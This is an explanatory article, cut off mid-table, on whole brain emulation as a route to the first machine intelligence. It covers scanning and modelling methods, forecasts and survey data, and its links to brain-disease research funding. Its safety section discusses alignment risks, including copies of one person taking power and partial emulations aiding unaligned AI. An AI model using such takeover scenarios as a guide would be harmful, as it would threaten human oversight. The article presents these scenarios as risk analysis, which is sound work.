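# Brain emulation as a route to the first machine intelligence, and its ties to research funding for mental illness and Alzheimer's disease

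## What a brain emulation is and what it would mean for one to come first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of building a machine intelligence by scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a computer model, and running the model. The model is meant to behave like the original because the same causal processes occur inside it. Science fiction calls this "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea into an engineering roadmap after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covered the same subject again. Some researchers have held that the first machine with human-level intelligence could come from this work rather than from a program that engineers design from scratch. The usual plan is to begin with small nervous systems, such as a worm's,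 and work up to larger ones. Much of the money for the underlying science comes from brain-mapping programmes whose stated purpose is to understand and treat brain disease, including Alzheimer's and mental illness.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026), a single neuron can make thousands or tens of thousands of connections, called synapses, to others. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels down its output fibre, the axon. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with experience. These changes are a large part of how brains learn. Slower chemical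 signals, including hormones and neuromodulators, change the state of whole circuits, as in sleep or hunger.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first one in 1986, for a worm with about 300 neurons. A connectome gives at best a rough idea of how strong each connection is, and it doesn't record what the cells were doing. Much of the difficulty of brain emulation comes from this missing information.

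### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern computer run an old machine's software by reproducing the states of the old processor and memory, without modelling their electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains. In their usage, an emulation matches a system's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description, whereas a simulation matches its outward results.

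They also give a stricter definition. A system has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under an input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X, rule F and output function G simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the match in outputs is not just a product of how G is chosen.

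Real brains probably fail the strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest initial difference would make a copy's behavior diverge from the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A copy that meets this standard behaves in a way the original could have, though not necessarily the way it did.

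Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, because the emulation includes its physical trace, or answer that there is none. The diary contains only a small amount of output from a very complicated system, and too many different systems could have produced the same pages.

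Putting real wiring into a program does not settle whether it is a brain emulation either. In September 2026, after the Janelia research campus released a connectome of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, videos circulated of "fly brains" playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the demonstrations whose source code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that it was overfitted to a single music track and did not generalise to others.

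Emulation is attractive as a route to intelligence because its builders would have to understand so little about how the brain works. They would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but they would not need to know why a patch of cortex is arranged as it is or how the parts together produce thought. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some functional understanding would be necessary, since someone has to decide which data matter and recognise when the model is wrong.

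### Recording, mapping and running

The 2008 roadmap lists three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan as a software model, and running the model. The 2025 list consists of recording activity in the living brain, mapping its structure after death, and running a model with a body attached. Adding live recording is a significant change, because the 2008 plan was to estimate the model's parameters from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording as indispensable because it supplies values that the wiring doesn't determine and data for checking the finished model.

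Researchers record much of the brain's activity with calcium imaging. They engineer neurons to produce a protein that glows when it binds calcium, which rushes into a neuron when it fires. Through a microscope, they can then follow many cells at once, up to about a million in the mouse cortex. The method is slow, often 1 to 30 frames a second, and misses individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes detect spikes to the millisecond, but only from the hundreds or few thousand cells near the probe. Functional MRI covers the whole human brain without surgery, but it measures blood oxygen rather than neural firing, and even an unusually fine scan combines the signals from tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre. Different circuits can also produce identical activity, so passive recording can't always tell them apart. To distinguish them, experimenters use optogenetics. They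 give chosen neurons light-sensitive proteins, switch them on or off with light, and see which other neurons respond.

Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. One millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images if each section is 20 nanometres thick, so even a very rare error can make the software lose track of it. Electron microscopy also shows very little chemistry, only shapes. Expansion microscopy addresses this by swelling the tissue in a gel, routinely 4- to 16-fold and in recent work 40-fold or more, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses and fluorescent labels can mark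 the molecules in them.

Then comes the model. In the simplest spiking version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one number u stands for the voltage across the cell's membrane. Incoming current pushes u up while it leaks back towards its resting value:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here I is the current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a constant that sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When u crosses a threshold, the model neuron spikes and u resets. This is called a "point" neuron because it has no shape. Compartment models divide the cell into segments, each with its own voltage. To include the ion channels that generate the spike, modelers use equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out for the squid's giant axon.

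An emulation can represent synapses as fixed numbers or let them strengthen and weaken with use. A model with fixed synapses cannot learn or form memories. In an embodied model, the output moves a simulated or robotic body, and the body's senses feed back into the model.

### The ladder of success

Researchers can make progress on all of this without having an emulation, so Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of what would count.

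| Rung | Name | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A full three-dimensional scan of one brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list together, with each low-level object in the brain matched to an object in the model |
| 3 | Functional emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of sleep |
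| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, for example by doing every task in some job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
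| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person |

The parts list, the scan and the database are milestones that Sandberg and Bostrom do not call emulations. They largely set aside the three versions of rung 6 because they consider them too hard to define precisely. The ladder also applies to animals. Someone who knew an animal should be able to recognise an individual emulation of its brain.

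A 2011 Oxford poll defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Functional emulation falls well short of this standard for "first machine intelligence", since a model that drifts in and out of something like sleep performs none of these tasks. Species-generic emulation of a human brain is the lowest level that meets it, because it includes everything people typically do and can learn. However, a generic human brain with nobody's memories would have no occupational skills, so its makers would have to educate it. A copy of a trained adult would already have those skills, so in practice the first machine intelligence reached this way would probably be an individual emulation, even if the claim does not strictly require one. Social role-fit is the natural way to check the result, provided the check covers many jobs. Questions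 about consciousness and personal identity do not need to be settled.

### How much detail

Sandberg and Bostrom use a separate eleven-level scale for how finely the model represents the brain, adapted from one by John Fiala, a workshop participant. Level 1 is classic AI, with no neurons. Level 2 treats brain regions as linked modules, and level 3 represents neurons or groups of neurons by their average activity. Level 4 represents individual neurons that spike and synapses whose states change. Level 5 adds the ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of the cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. The remaining levels cover proteins and gene expression (7), the states and positions of protein complexes (8 and 9), single molecules (10) and quantum interactions (11).

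The computing power and raw data needed rise steeply towards level 11. An emulation nearer level 1 requires more understanding of the brain, because a modeller who leaves out the molecules has to know what they were contributing.

An informal poll at the 2007 workshop leaned towards levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala expected that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything the cell's chemistry contributes to its computing would probably take level 6 or finer. These guesses are thin evidence, since the acknowledgements name thirteen participants, from fields ranging from neurobiology to nanotechnology, and nobody had an emulation to test the guesses on. The estimates also depend on scale separation, the disputed premise that below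 some level a simple summary can replace the finer workings without changing behaviour.

By 2025 there were enough working models that the term "brain emulation" needed a definition. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation" on its website. The model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish cell types, use at least point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. These conditions correspond roughly to level 4.

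The numerical threshold for "approximately all" has changed. The September 2025 text defines "whole brain" as 90 percent of the neurons. For a human, a model could therefore omit 8.6 billion neurons. The cerebral cortex has only about 16 billion (most of the brain's other neurons are in the cerebellum), so a model could in principle lack half the cortex and still qualify. The website's version requires 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume, which closes most of that loophole.

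None of the website's five conditions concerns learning, so a model with fixed synapses could count as a minimal emulation and still fail the species-generic rung, which requires the full learning capacity of the species. Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting the minimum only makes a model a candidate and doesn't show how faithful it is. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion for lay readers, Schons requires more of a "biologically faithful" emulation: connections that grow and disappear, neurons with many compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. A model that met these requirements would be much closer to what the claim about machine intelligence needs.

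### Three routes, and a claim that could be wrong

Engineers build and train designed AI without copying any brain's wiring. Today's language models are an example. They start with random parameters, and training on enormous amounts of text adjusts those parameters to improve the models' predictions. Brain-inspired AI, which some writers call neuromorphic, borrows principles from neuroscience without copying any one brain. One reason to pursue it, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, is that people learn a language from a small fraction of the data that AI models need, and understanding how might help engineers build better AI. Emulation copies a brain's structure and, with it, the brain's abilities.

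*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares AI to glass crystal, which imitates a diamond's sparkle, and brain emulation to a lab-grown diamond. The comparison is fair if the aim is to study brains. But in a race to human-level performance, AI can come first by matching what a brain does without reproducing how it works.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a pathway independent of machine learning, with different bottlenecks and milestones that are easier to measure, such as scanning resolution. But the two are only partly independent. The software that traces neurons through microscope images uses machine learning, so progress in designed AI also helps emulation.

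The testable claim is that the first machine able to substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks will be an emulation of a human brain, species-generic or better, and that its abilities will come from the brain's structure, not from training on what people write and do. The claim is false if a designed or brain-inspired system reaches that level first, however much neuroscience went into it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses a weaker possibility, that emulations might reduce risk during the development of AI beyond human level, which they could do without being first.

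The claim that brain emulation will come first is about order, so a distant date for emulation does not refute it. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, emulating a human brain is likely a few decades away. Schons wrote in October 2025 that language models had already surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks. For emulation to come first, designed AI would have to take longer than those few decades to get from many cognitive tasks to virtually all of them.

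### Why health research enters the story

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation itself, so the field relies largely on tools and data that other people produce for other purposes, mainly medicine. The world's largest funder of neuroscience is the US National Institutes of Health, whose mission is to improve the nation's health. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review attributes most of the economic effects of neuroscience to the search for treatments for conditions such as Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, depression, schizophrenia and addiction. It cites a projection that the annual US cost of treating Alzheimer's alone will rise from $305 billion in 2020 to $1 trillion by 2050. Researchers can use maps of the brain's cells to compare healthy and diseased tissue, and the same mapping methods supply parts of what an emulation needs. Some clinicians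 also want the emulations themselves, to test neurological and psychiatric treatments before the slow and expensive trials in living subjects.

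## Arguments that emulation would come first, and arguments that it would not

The case for emulation coming first starts from the guess that AI will be very hard to design. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if designing an intelligent system from scratch turned out to be one of the hardest design tasks people had ever faced. Computers might then become roughly as powerful as a human brain well before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence, and the obvious thing to run on them would be a copied brain.

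### Copying without understanding

Hanson compared brain emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. Programmers can port a program they don't understand, provided they understand its language. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and people copying a brain could learn it without understanding the brain's larger organisation. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about a world of emulations, makes the same comparison.

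Hanson expected that a good enough model of the brain's units exists, for two reasons. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so each unit has a finite number of states and interacts only with what is near it. Brains also tolerate small disturbances, so small errors in the model should not ruin the emulation. He added that the model might be hard to find.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation appeared to have a well-defined goal, which seemed achievable by extrapolating current technology. For artificial intelligence, they saw no "clear metric of how far we are from success". In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom still thought that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory.

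Put together, these points make an argument:

1. Engineers can copy a brain into software if they know its parts, its connections and the local rules of change, even if they don't know how these produce intelligence.
2. Scanning and computing are improving steadily enough for forecasters to extrapolate them to the scale of a human brain.
3. Designed AI requires a theory of how intelligence works, and nobody can say how far off that theory is.
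4. Finding the theory will take longer than copying a brain.
5. Therefore the first human-level machine intelligence will be an emulation.

None of these writers asserted the whole argument. Hanson called his scenario "rather likely" but made it depend on AI being hard, and Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned the risk that AI would overtake emulation. The weakest step is the claim that developing a theory of intelligence will take longer than copying a brain. The lack of a metric for progress toward such a theory doesn't support this claim, because the theory could be close even if nobody can measure how close.

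In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a tidier argument for a weaker conclusion. He argued that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that if we emulate it there will be AI. So there will be AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The argument is about whether machines can reach human-level intelligence, and Chalmers explicitly left open which method would get there first. He listed artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as other routes, and doubted only direct programming.

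### How far down the copy has to go

Copying parts and rules works only if scale separation holds, meaning that the modeller can leave out the finest workings. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the example of a laser. Physicists can predict how its light builds up and dies away without following individual atoms, because the atoms' motions and the light's behaviour happen on very different scales. Turbulent fluids have no such gap, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. They didn't know which of these the brain resembles, and accepted that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no level below which detail can be left out.

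Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions, which is evidence that small events in the brain can matter. This alone is not much of a problem for emulation, since a model of every neuron would include that one. Emulation is harder if events inside a neuron have the same kind of influence.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Daniel Eth, then in applied physics at Yale, points out that neuroscientists once pictured neurons as simple nodes passing spikes across passive synapses. They have since found computation inside cell bodies, axons and dendrites. Neurons also influence one another through local electric fields and through chemicals that drift in the fluid between cells, and non-spiking cells called glia can alter the signals. Most of this came as a surprise, and Eth thinks it naive to expect no more surprises.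 He argues that emulation would require observing these processes inside living brains at the scale of nanometres. He doubts Sandberg and Bostrom's alternative, which combines mass scanning of dead tissue with experiments on neurons in a dish, because biological systems can behave differently outside the body.

But a new mechanism does not always require a finer model. Many synapses weaken or strengthen for a fraction of a second after heavy use, and modellers usually capture this with one to three extra numbers per synapse. Some chemicals spread so quickly and widely that a coarse grid could represent them. The need for a finer model depends on whether a short summary can stand in for the mechanism, and a list of mechanisms can't show that. Eth's list is stronger evidence that an emulation would need far more measurement than a wiring diagram provides. Sandberg and Bostrom largely agree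 with him about neuromodulators. They considered it probably crucial to model all of them, although researchers had not yet found them all at the time.

Supporters also argue that an emulation might tolerate some errors because the brain is robust. James Miller notes in *Singularity Rising* that people go on thinking much as before after a blow to the head, an infection or a change of temperature. But he acknowledges that brains evolved to withstand the disturbances animals actually met, and a computer model could introduce errors of a different kind.

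Chalmers argues that if no higher level works, the emulator can go down to the particles, since physicists can in principle simulate microscopic processes as closely as they like. That may be enough for his argument, which allows centuries for emulation to succeed. It doesn't help show that emulation would come first, because the computing needed rises steeply with every step down. For emulation to come first, scale separation therefore has to hold at a level that needs a feasible amount of computing. The only way to find out whether it does is to build models of small neural systems at several levels of detail and compare them with the originals.

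### Whether a scan reveals what the parts do

Even if the brain can be simulated at a convenient level of detail, the model still needs numerical values. The 2008 plan was to estimate them from the scan, using software that could, for instance, infer a synapse's strength from its appearance. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this as an open question and proposed scanning a neural system whose workings are already known to see whether the images alone give the right values. If they don't, the roadmap needs a hybrid method or an entirely new kind of scan.

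Later evidence leans against the idea that a wiring diagram is enough to simulate a brain. In an article by MIT's McGovern Institute, one researcher concludes that the diagram alone lacks the necessary information, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a lack of experimental data is now a bigger obstacle to better models than hardware or algorithms.

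This weakens the claim that emulation is a matter of extrapolation. The 2008 roadmap sorted the necessary technologies by who would pay for them. Computing had a mass market, while microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience depended on research budgets and niche customers. Few people were working on tools that had almost no use outside emulation, such as methods for measuring function from images or for identifying synapses and cell types automatically. Sandberg and Bostrom called this last group the hardest to forecast. They also expected money to help less with a lack of understanding than with a shortage of microscopes or processors. Computing is therefore the trend that forecasters can extrapolate most confidently, but it matters least to the present bottleneck.

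Researchers could instead use training to find the missing numbers, adjusting a model with the right wiring until it behaves like the animal. Ila Fiete, also at MIT, sees some promise in early studies that use machine learning this way to infer what individual neurons do. The method is reasonable, but it blurs the distinction between copying a brain and designing an AI, which the argument relies on. If enough of the model's behaviour comes from training rather than copying, the result is a designed AI built on a brain's wiring.

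### Training needs no theory of intelligence either

People who argue that emulation would come first say that researchers could copy a brain without the understanding they would need to design an intelligence. *The Age of Em* describes AI research as design of this kind, more than half a century of attempts to "directly and explicitly design and write software" that does what the brain does. The contrast would be fair if explicit design were the only alternative to emulation.

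Chalmers had already described other routes to machine intelligence. He argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without forethought, people should be able to produce it without a full theory, by evolving or training programs. At the time, he thought that software was the bottleneck and that nobody had come close to the right algorithms. But a learning algorithm should be much easier to discover than a theory of everything the learner ends up able to do. Bostrom, who disliked brute-force methods on safety grounds, made the related point that huge amounts of hardware can to some extent substitute for mathematical insight.

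The crudest brute-force approach, rerunning the evolution of nervous systems on a computer, looked hopeless. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, estimated that this would take between 10^30 and 10^40 FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is a year of computing at one arithmetic operation per second. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Grace, 2014), a thread in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano reckoned that 500 billion dollars would buy about 10^20 FLOPS-years. That is less than the estimate by a factor of at least ten billion.

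Training language models on human writing avoids most of that search, since the text already contains much of what people know. Engineers wrote the learning procedure but did not have to write or understand the abilities it produced. The claim that designed AI requires a theory of intelligence is therefore false as it stands. Not needing such a theory was supposed to be an advantage of emulation, but designed AI shares it.

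Hanson expected powerful computers to arrive before a scanned brain, but anyone can use those computers to train AI in the meantime. Eth notes that hardware and AI research speed each other up, because faster machines allow more experiments and better algorithms help to design chips. He adds that emulation presumably needs more hardware than brain-inspired AI, since it has to simulate details that an engineer could skip. Hanson's scenario needed a long period of abundant computing without human-level AI, but abundant computing makes such a period less likely.

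His conditional claim still holds, because emulation could come first if training stalled before machines could do virtually all cognitive tasks and the stall lasted long enough to copy a human brain. In 1994, supporters could reasonably assume such a stall, but now they have to argue for it.

### What half an emulation is good for

Even if training had stalled and only the brain could show the way forward, emulation might not come first. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a push towards emulation may instead yield brain-inspired AI. According to his 2014 article, the technology would allow a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind well before a faithful copy of a person, and the work would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before either.

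The 2008 roadmap contains an early form of this objection. Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that if researchers could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules, the simulation might serve as a general learning system. That would be a success for AI without a complete scan of anyone's brain.

Eth argues that researchers are likely to build brain-inspired AI before they can emulate a brain, because they can do it with a wider range of partial knowledge. An emulation has to match one particular brain, so its makers need the details of every kind of part. Makers of brain-inspired AI need principles, and where they don't know how the brain performs a step, they can substitute an algorithm that does the same job. A system with such substitutions would not be an emulation.

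Supporters can answer, as Sandberg and Bostrom do, that knowing the brain's details is different from knowing the principles by which it works. A team with a perfect scan and good models of neurons might build an emulation without producing anything useful to AI engineers along the way. Grace compared this to stealing a technology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Small improvements in lock-picking yield nothing until the lock opens, when the whole technology becomes available at once.

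Christiano replied that there is a continuum between learning useful principles from brains and copying them in detail. Better understanding of the brain would make emulations cheaper to run, and would let people reproduce some features of human thought for other uses before a full copy was affordable. On that view, emulation itself is somewhat unlikely, and AI progress instead speeds up as people get better at learning from the brain. He still allowed for Grace's case, in which neuroscience stays poor while imaging and computing become good enough for a copy. Grace held that a jump was likely along much of the continuum, wherever copying still produced a large part of the result.

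The dispute is over how much researchers would have to understand about the brain in order to copy it. If a scan gave them everything they needed, they could copy a brain without learning much about how it works. But data about function are scarce, so to get a model working, researchers have to discover how synapses change, test those rules in small circuits and build parts that behave correctly. AI engineers could use each of these results, and might therefore build a machine intelligence before emulation succeeds. This objection looks stronger now than it did when emulation seemed to be mainly a matter of slicing and imaging.

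Eth's own answer is to develop nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside living brain tissue at a resolution finer than a cell. The probes should help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, which can probably be built without them, while emulation probably cannot. He admits that they would also help brain-inspired AI arrive before AI that is not modelled on the brain. He thinks the benefit outweighs this risk, because emulation and brain-inspired AI should arrive close together, and a small speedup is more likely to change which comes first when the gap is small.

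This depends on guesses about timing, and Eth gives no measurements to support them. The probes could also speed up brain-inspired AI. A device that can observe thousands of living synapses as they change would be excellent for discovering how the brain learns, which is what makers of brain-inspired AI would most like to know. And if designed AI reaches machine intelligence by training alone, whether emulation arrives before brain-inspired AI no longer determines which machine is first.

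### Whether emulation first would be safer

Some people who doubt that emulation will come first would still like it to. Their reason is alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI to pursue goals that are good for people. In a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon presented a case that she and Carl Shulman had worked out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Salamon argued that the space of possible goals is enormous, that most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill us, and that building an AI with goals we could live with requires great precision. An emulation of a person would start with a person's goals. People would also know relatively well what to expect from it, so they could do much of the safety work before the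 technology arrived.

The talk's boldest claim is that the first project to reach emulation could give its emulated researchers four thousand years to design a safer AI. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. A similar lead in emulation would provide four thousand years of working time if the project had the hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than human thought. Computers would also seem slower to the emulated researchers, so they would have longer to watch an experimental AI program and notice trouble.

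Hanson noted in 1994 that the whole world would seem sluggish to a fast emulation, and the figure of four thousand years does not account for this. If safety research consists mostly of thinking, the lead is that long. But if it consists of training and testing large AI systems, the researchers would get only four years' worth of computing in that time. The lead also helps safety only if the project chooses to use it for that purpose.

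Salamon acknowledged other doubts. Emulation is not a stable state, because emulated researchers could design AGI sooner than biological ones, and the plan is meant to make AGI's creation safe. A group of copies of one person might take power. Whoever controlled the hardware could keep emulated workers' loyalties from changing by repeatedly restoring them to a saved state. Competition could erode human values. She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, since its three inputs (hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also speed up brain-like AI. She concluded that the idea deserved investigation.

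Hanson's essay describes how competition might change the values of emulations. Suppose an emulated contract lawyer is willing to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Even if most emulations refused, a few like her would keep multiplying until pay in the profession fell to the lowest level any of them would accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of one person. Over time, values that favour copying would spread. Hanson was fairly optimistic about this, because total wealth should rise. But it weakens the argument that emulation would be safe, because only the first emulations could be counted on to have human values.

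Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, because people would want to choose decent candidates, but he concedes that a market would select for profitable workers. He is partly reassured by Hanson's prediction in *The Age of Em* that most emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. Hanson also tentatively predicts that they would coordinate better and prepare more for large disasters. But Eth notes that Hanson's world would also be fiercely competitive, which could tempt firms to skip safeguards.

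In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's main argument against developing emulation first is that the world would probably go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. AI free of the brain's constraints is ultimately more powerful than emulation, so it would probably follow, and the world would face the dangers of the AI transition as well as those of the transition to emulation.

Eth replies that the steps are not equally dangerous. The world already contains billions of human-level minds, and none of them has taken it over. Psychologists and psychiatrists know something about screening people for antisocial tendencies, and brains tolerate small faults. An emulation would also be hard to improve quickly, because the brain's design is a tangle. Chalmers supports this last point: beyond a certain level of accuracy, emulating a brain better does not make it more intelligent. If emulations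 then made the arrival of AI safer, the extra step could be worth taking. Write e for the chance that the arrival of emulation ends in catastrophe, a for the chance that AI does so when biological humans build it, and a′ for the chance that it does so when emulations have come first. Emulation first is safer only if

e + (1 − e) · a′ < a

With a at 30 percent and e at 5 percent, for example, a′ would have to be below about 26 percent. These numbers are illustrations, and neither Bostrom nor Eth gives any. Eth in effect assumes that e is small and that emulations would bring a′ well below that threshold. The first assumption is easier to accept than the second, which depends on who is copied and how the market affects the copies afterwards.

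Bostrom saw no clear reason why a world of emulations should change more slowly than a world with AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a later set of notes from the same reading group, points out that emulation could arrive abruptly for an unusual reason. According to the 2008 roadmap, this depends on which technology is ready last. If it is computing power, emulations of larger and larger animals appear over the years, and society has time to adjust. If it is scanning resolution, image interpretation or neural modelling, enough computing power already exists, and a small project could go from emulating simple animals to emulating people with little warning.

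### The charge that emulation research does harm

All of this assumes that the research succeeds. A recent forum post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, accepts that a true human emulation would be worth its risks but argues against trying to build one, because a project that stops partway leaves behind partial brain emulations or the knowledge needed to make them. A partial emulation could be as modest as a model of one neuron that stays accurate over long periods. AI developers are well placed to build more capable systems from partial emulations, which carry none of the human values that made the full emulation attractive. On this view, the research is net harmful until near the end, which few projects would reach.

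Eth had plotted a similar curve of safety against likeness to the human brain. On it, safety falls as an AI becomes more brain-like, because the AI gets messier and harder to give chosen goals, and brain-inspired AI is at the lowest point. Safety rises again only near full emulation, when human values are copied along with everything else.

The post discusses several ways around this problem. A single project might keep everything secret until it finished, but the author thinks such a large effort would leak. Researchers might copy the fast electrical activity and leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn. The resulting emulation would be accurate for perhaps half a minute and unable to form new concepts or lasting memories, so it would be little more useful than a language model. If researchers instead filled the gaps by training, the artificial learning rules would gradually make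 the mind less like its human original.

One weakness of the argument is that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. The post grants this, and explains it by saying that emulation has not got far enough to be dangerous. That may be right, but it makes the harm a prediction about research nobody has done yet. The harm also depends on AI developers needing insights from the brain. The post allows that an emulation project would add little danger if someone else had already worked out the brain's key algorithms, and much the same holds if training reaches human level without them. In that case emulation would also be too late to help with the first transition, so both its hoped-for benefit and its harm would be smaller.

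Advocates still have hope for emulation. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* presents it as a way to understand human nature well enough to make alignment possible, but acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the best path and no firm idea how much money or time each path would need. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sensibly starts with how soon emulation could come relative to superintelligence, then considers whether it would help.

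The best reply to the charge of harm distinguishes between kinds of research. A commenter mostly agrees with the post but makes an exception for mapping whole-brain connectomes, some of which the commenter considers clearly beneficial. A wiring map does not show an AI developer how the brain learns, and the post's author has some sympathy with the exception. But it is of limited use to anyone who wants to finish an emulation. A species-generic emulation has to learn as people do, so its builders would eventually need the learning rules that make the rest of the work risky to publish.

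## What surveys and forecasts said, and how they have fared

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute gave participants at its machine intelligence conference in Oxford a short survey about what they expected. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the results. People often cite the survey as evidence that experts once took emulation seriously as the first route to machine intelligence, so its questions and respondents matter.

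### The Oxford poll of January 2011

Thirty-five people returned the form, about 41 percent of the participants. Its definition of human-level machine intelligence included creative scientific work, common sense and social skills. Thirty-two respondents answered a question about how similar the first such machine would be to the human brain, circling the one of three options they thought most likely.

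| Option on the form | Answers |
|---|---|
| Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation, or "uploading") | 8 |
| Substantially inspired by biology | 12 |
| Completely artificial (related to the brain as planes are to birds) | 12 |

If the three options had been equally popular, each would have attracted 10 or 11 people. A chi-squared test measures how far the real counts are from that:

χ² = (8 − 10.67)²/10.67 + 2 · (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 = 1.0

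With three options, chance alone produces a gap at least this big about 61 percent of the time. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise concluded that the answers were indistinguishable from an even split. So the poll doesn't show that emulation was the least favoured route, let alone the favourite.

Eight of the 32 people who answered this question, or 25 percent, favoured emulation. They were not a random sample of some larger body of experts, since they chose to attend this conference and to fill in the form. Even if they had been, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 13 to 42 percent. A response rate of 41 percent implies about 85 participants, so about 53 did not answer the question. The share of all participants who favoured emulation could therefore in principle have been as low as 9 percent or as high as 72.

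The share is also not a probability, because someone who gave emulation a 40 percent chance and the other two options 30 percent each would have circled emulation, just like someone who was certain of it.

The respondents knew the subject, and on average rated their earlier thinking about it as close to a minor research focus. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering and six in philosophy. Their answers about the type of machine did not differ significantly by field, though groups this small would reveal only a very large difference. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and advised taking it with "a large grain of salt", partly because some people had come in groups that presumably shared views. The poll shows only that in 2011 a noticeable minority of interested people thought emulation the most likely first route, while three quarters of those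 who answered expected something else.

### What 170 respondents thought would help

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose several of 17 options, which included "no method".

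| Group | Invited | Answered | Ticked emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | not given |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 46% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | not given |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 0% |
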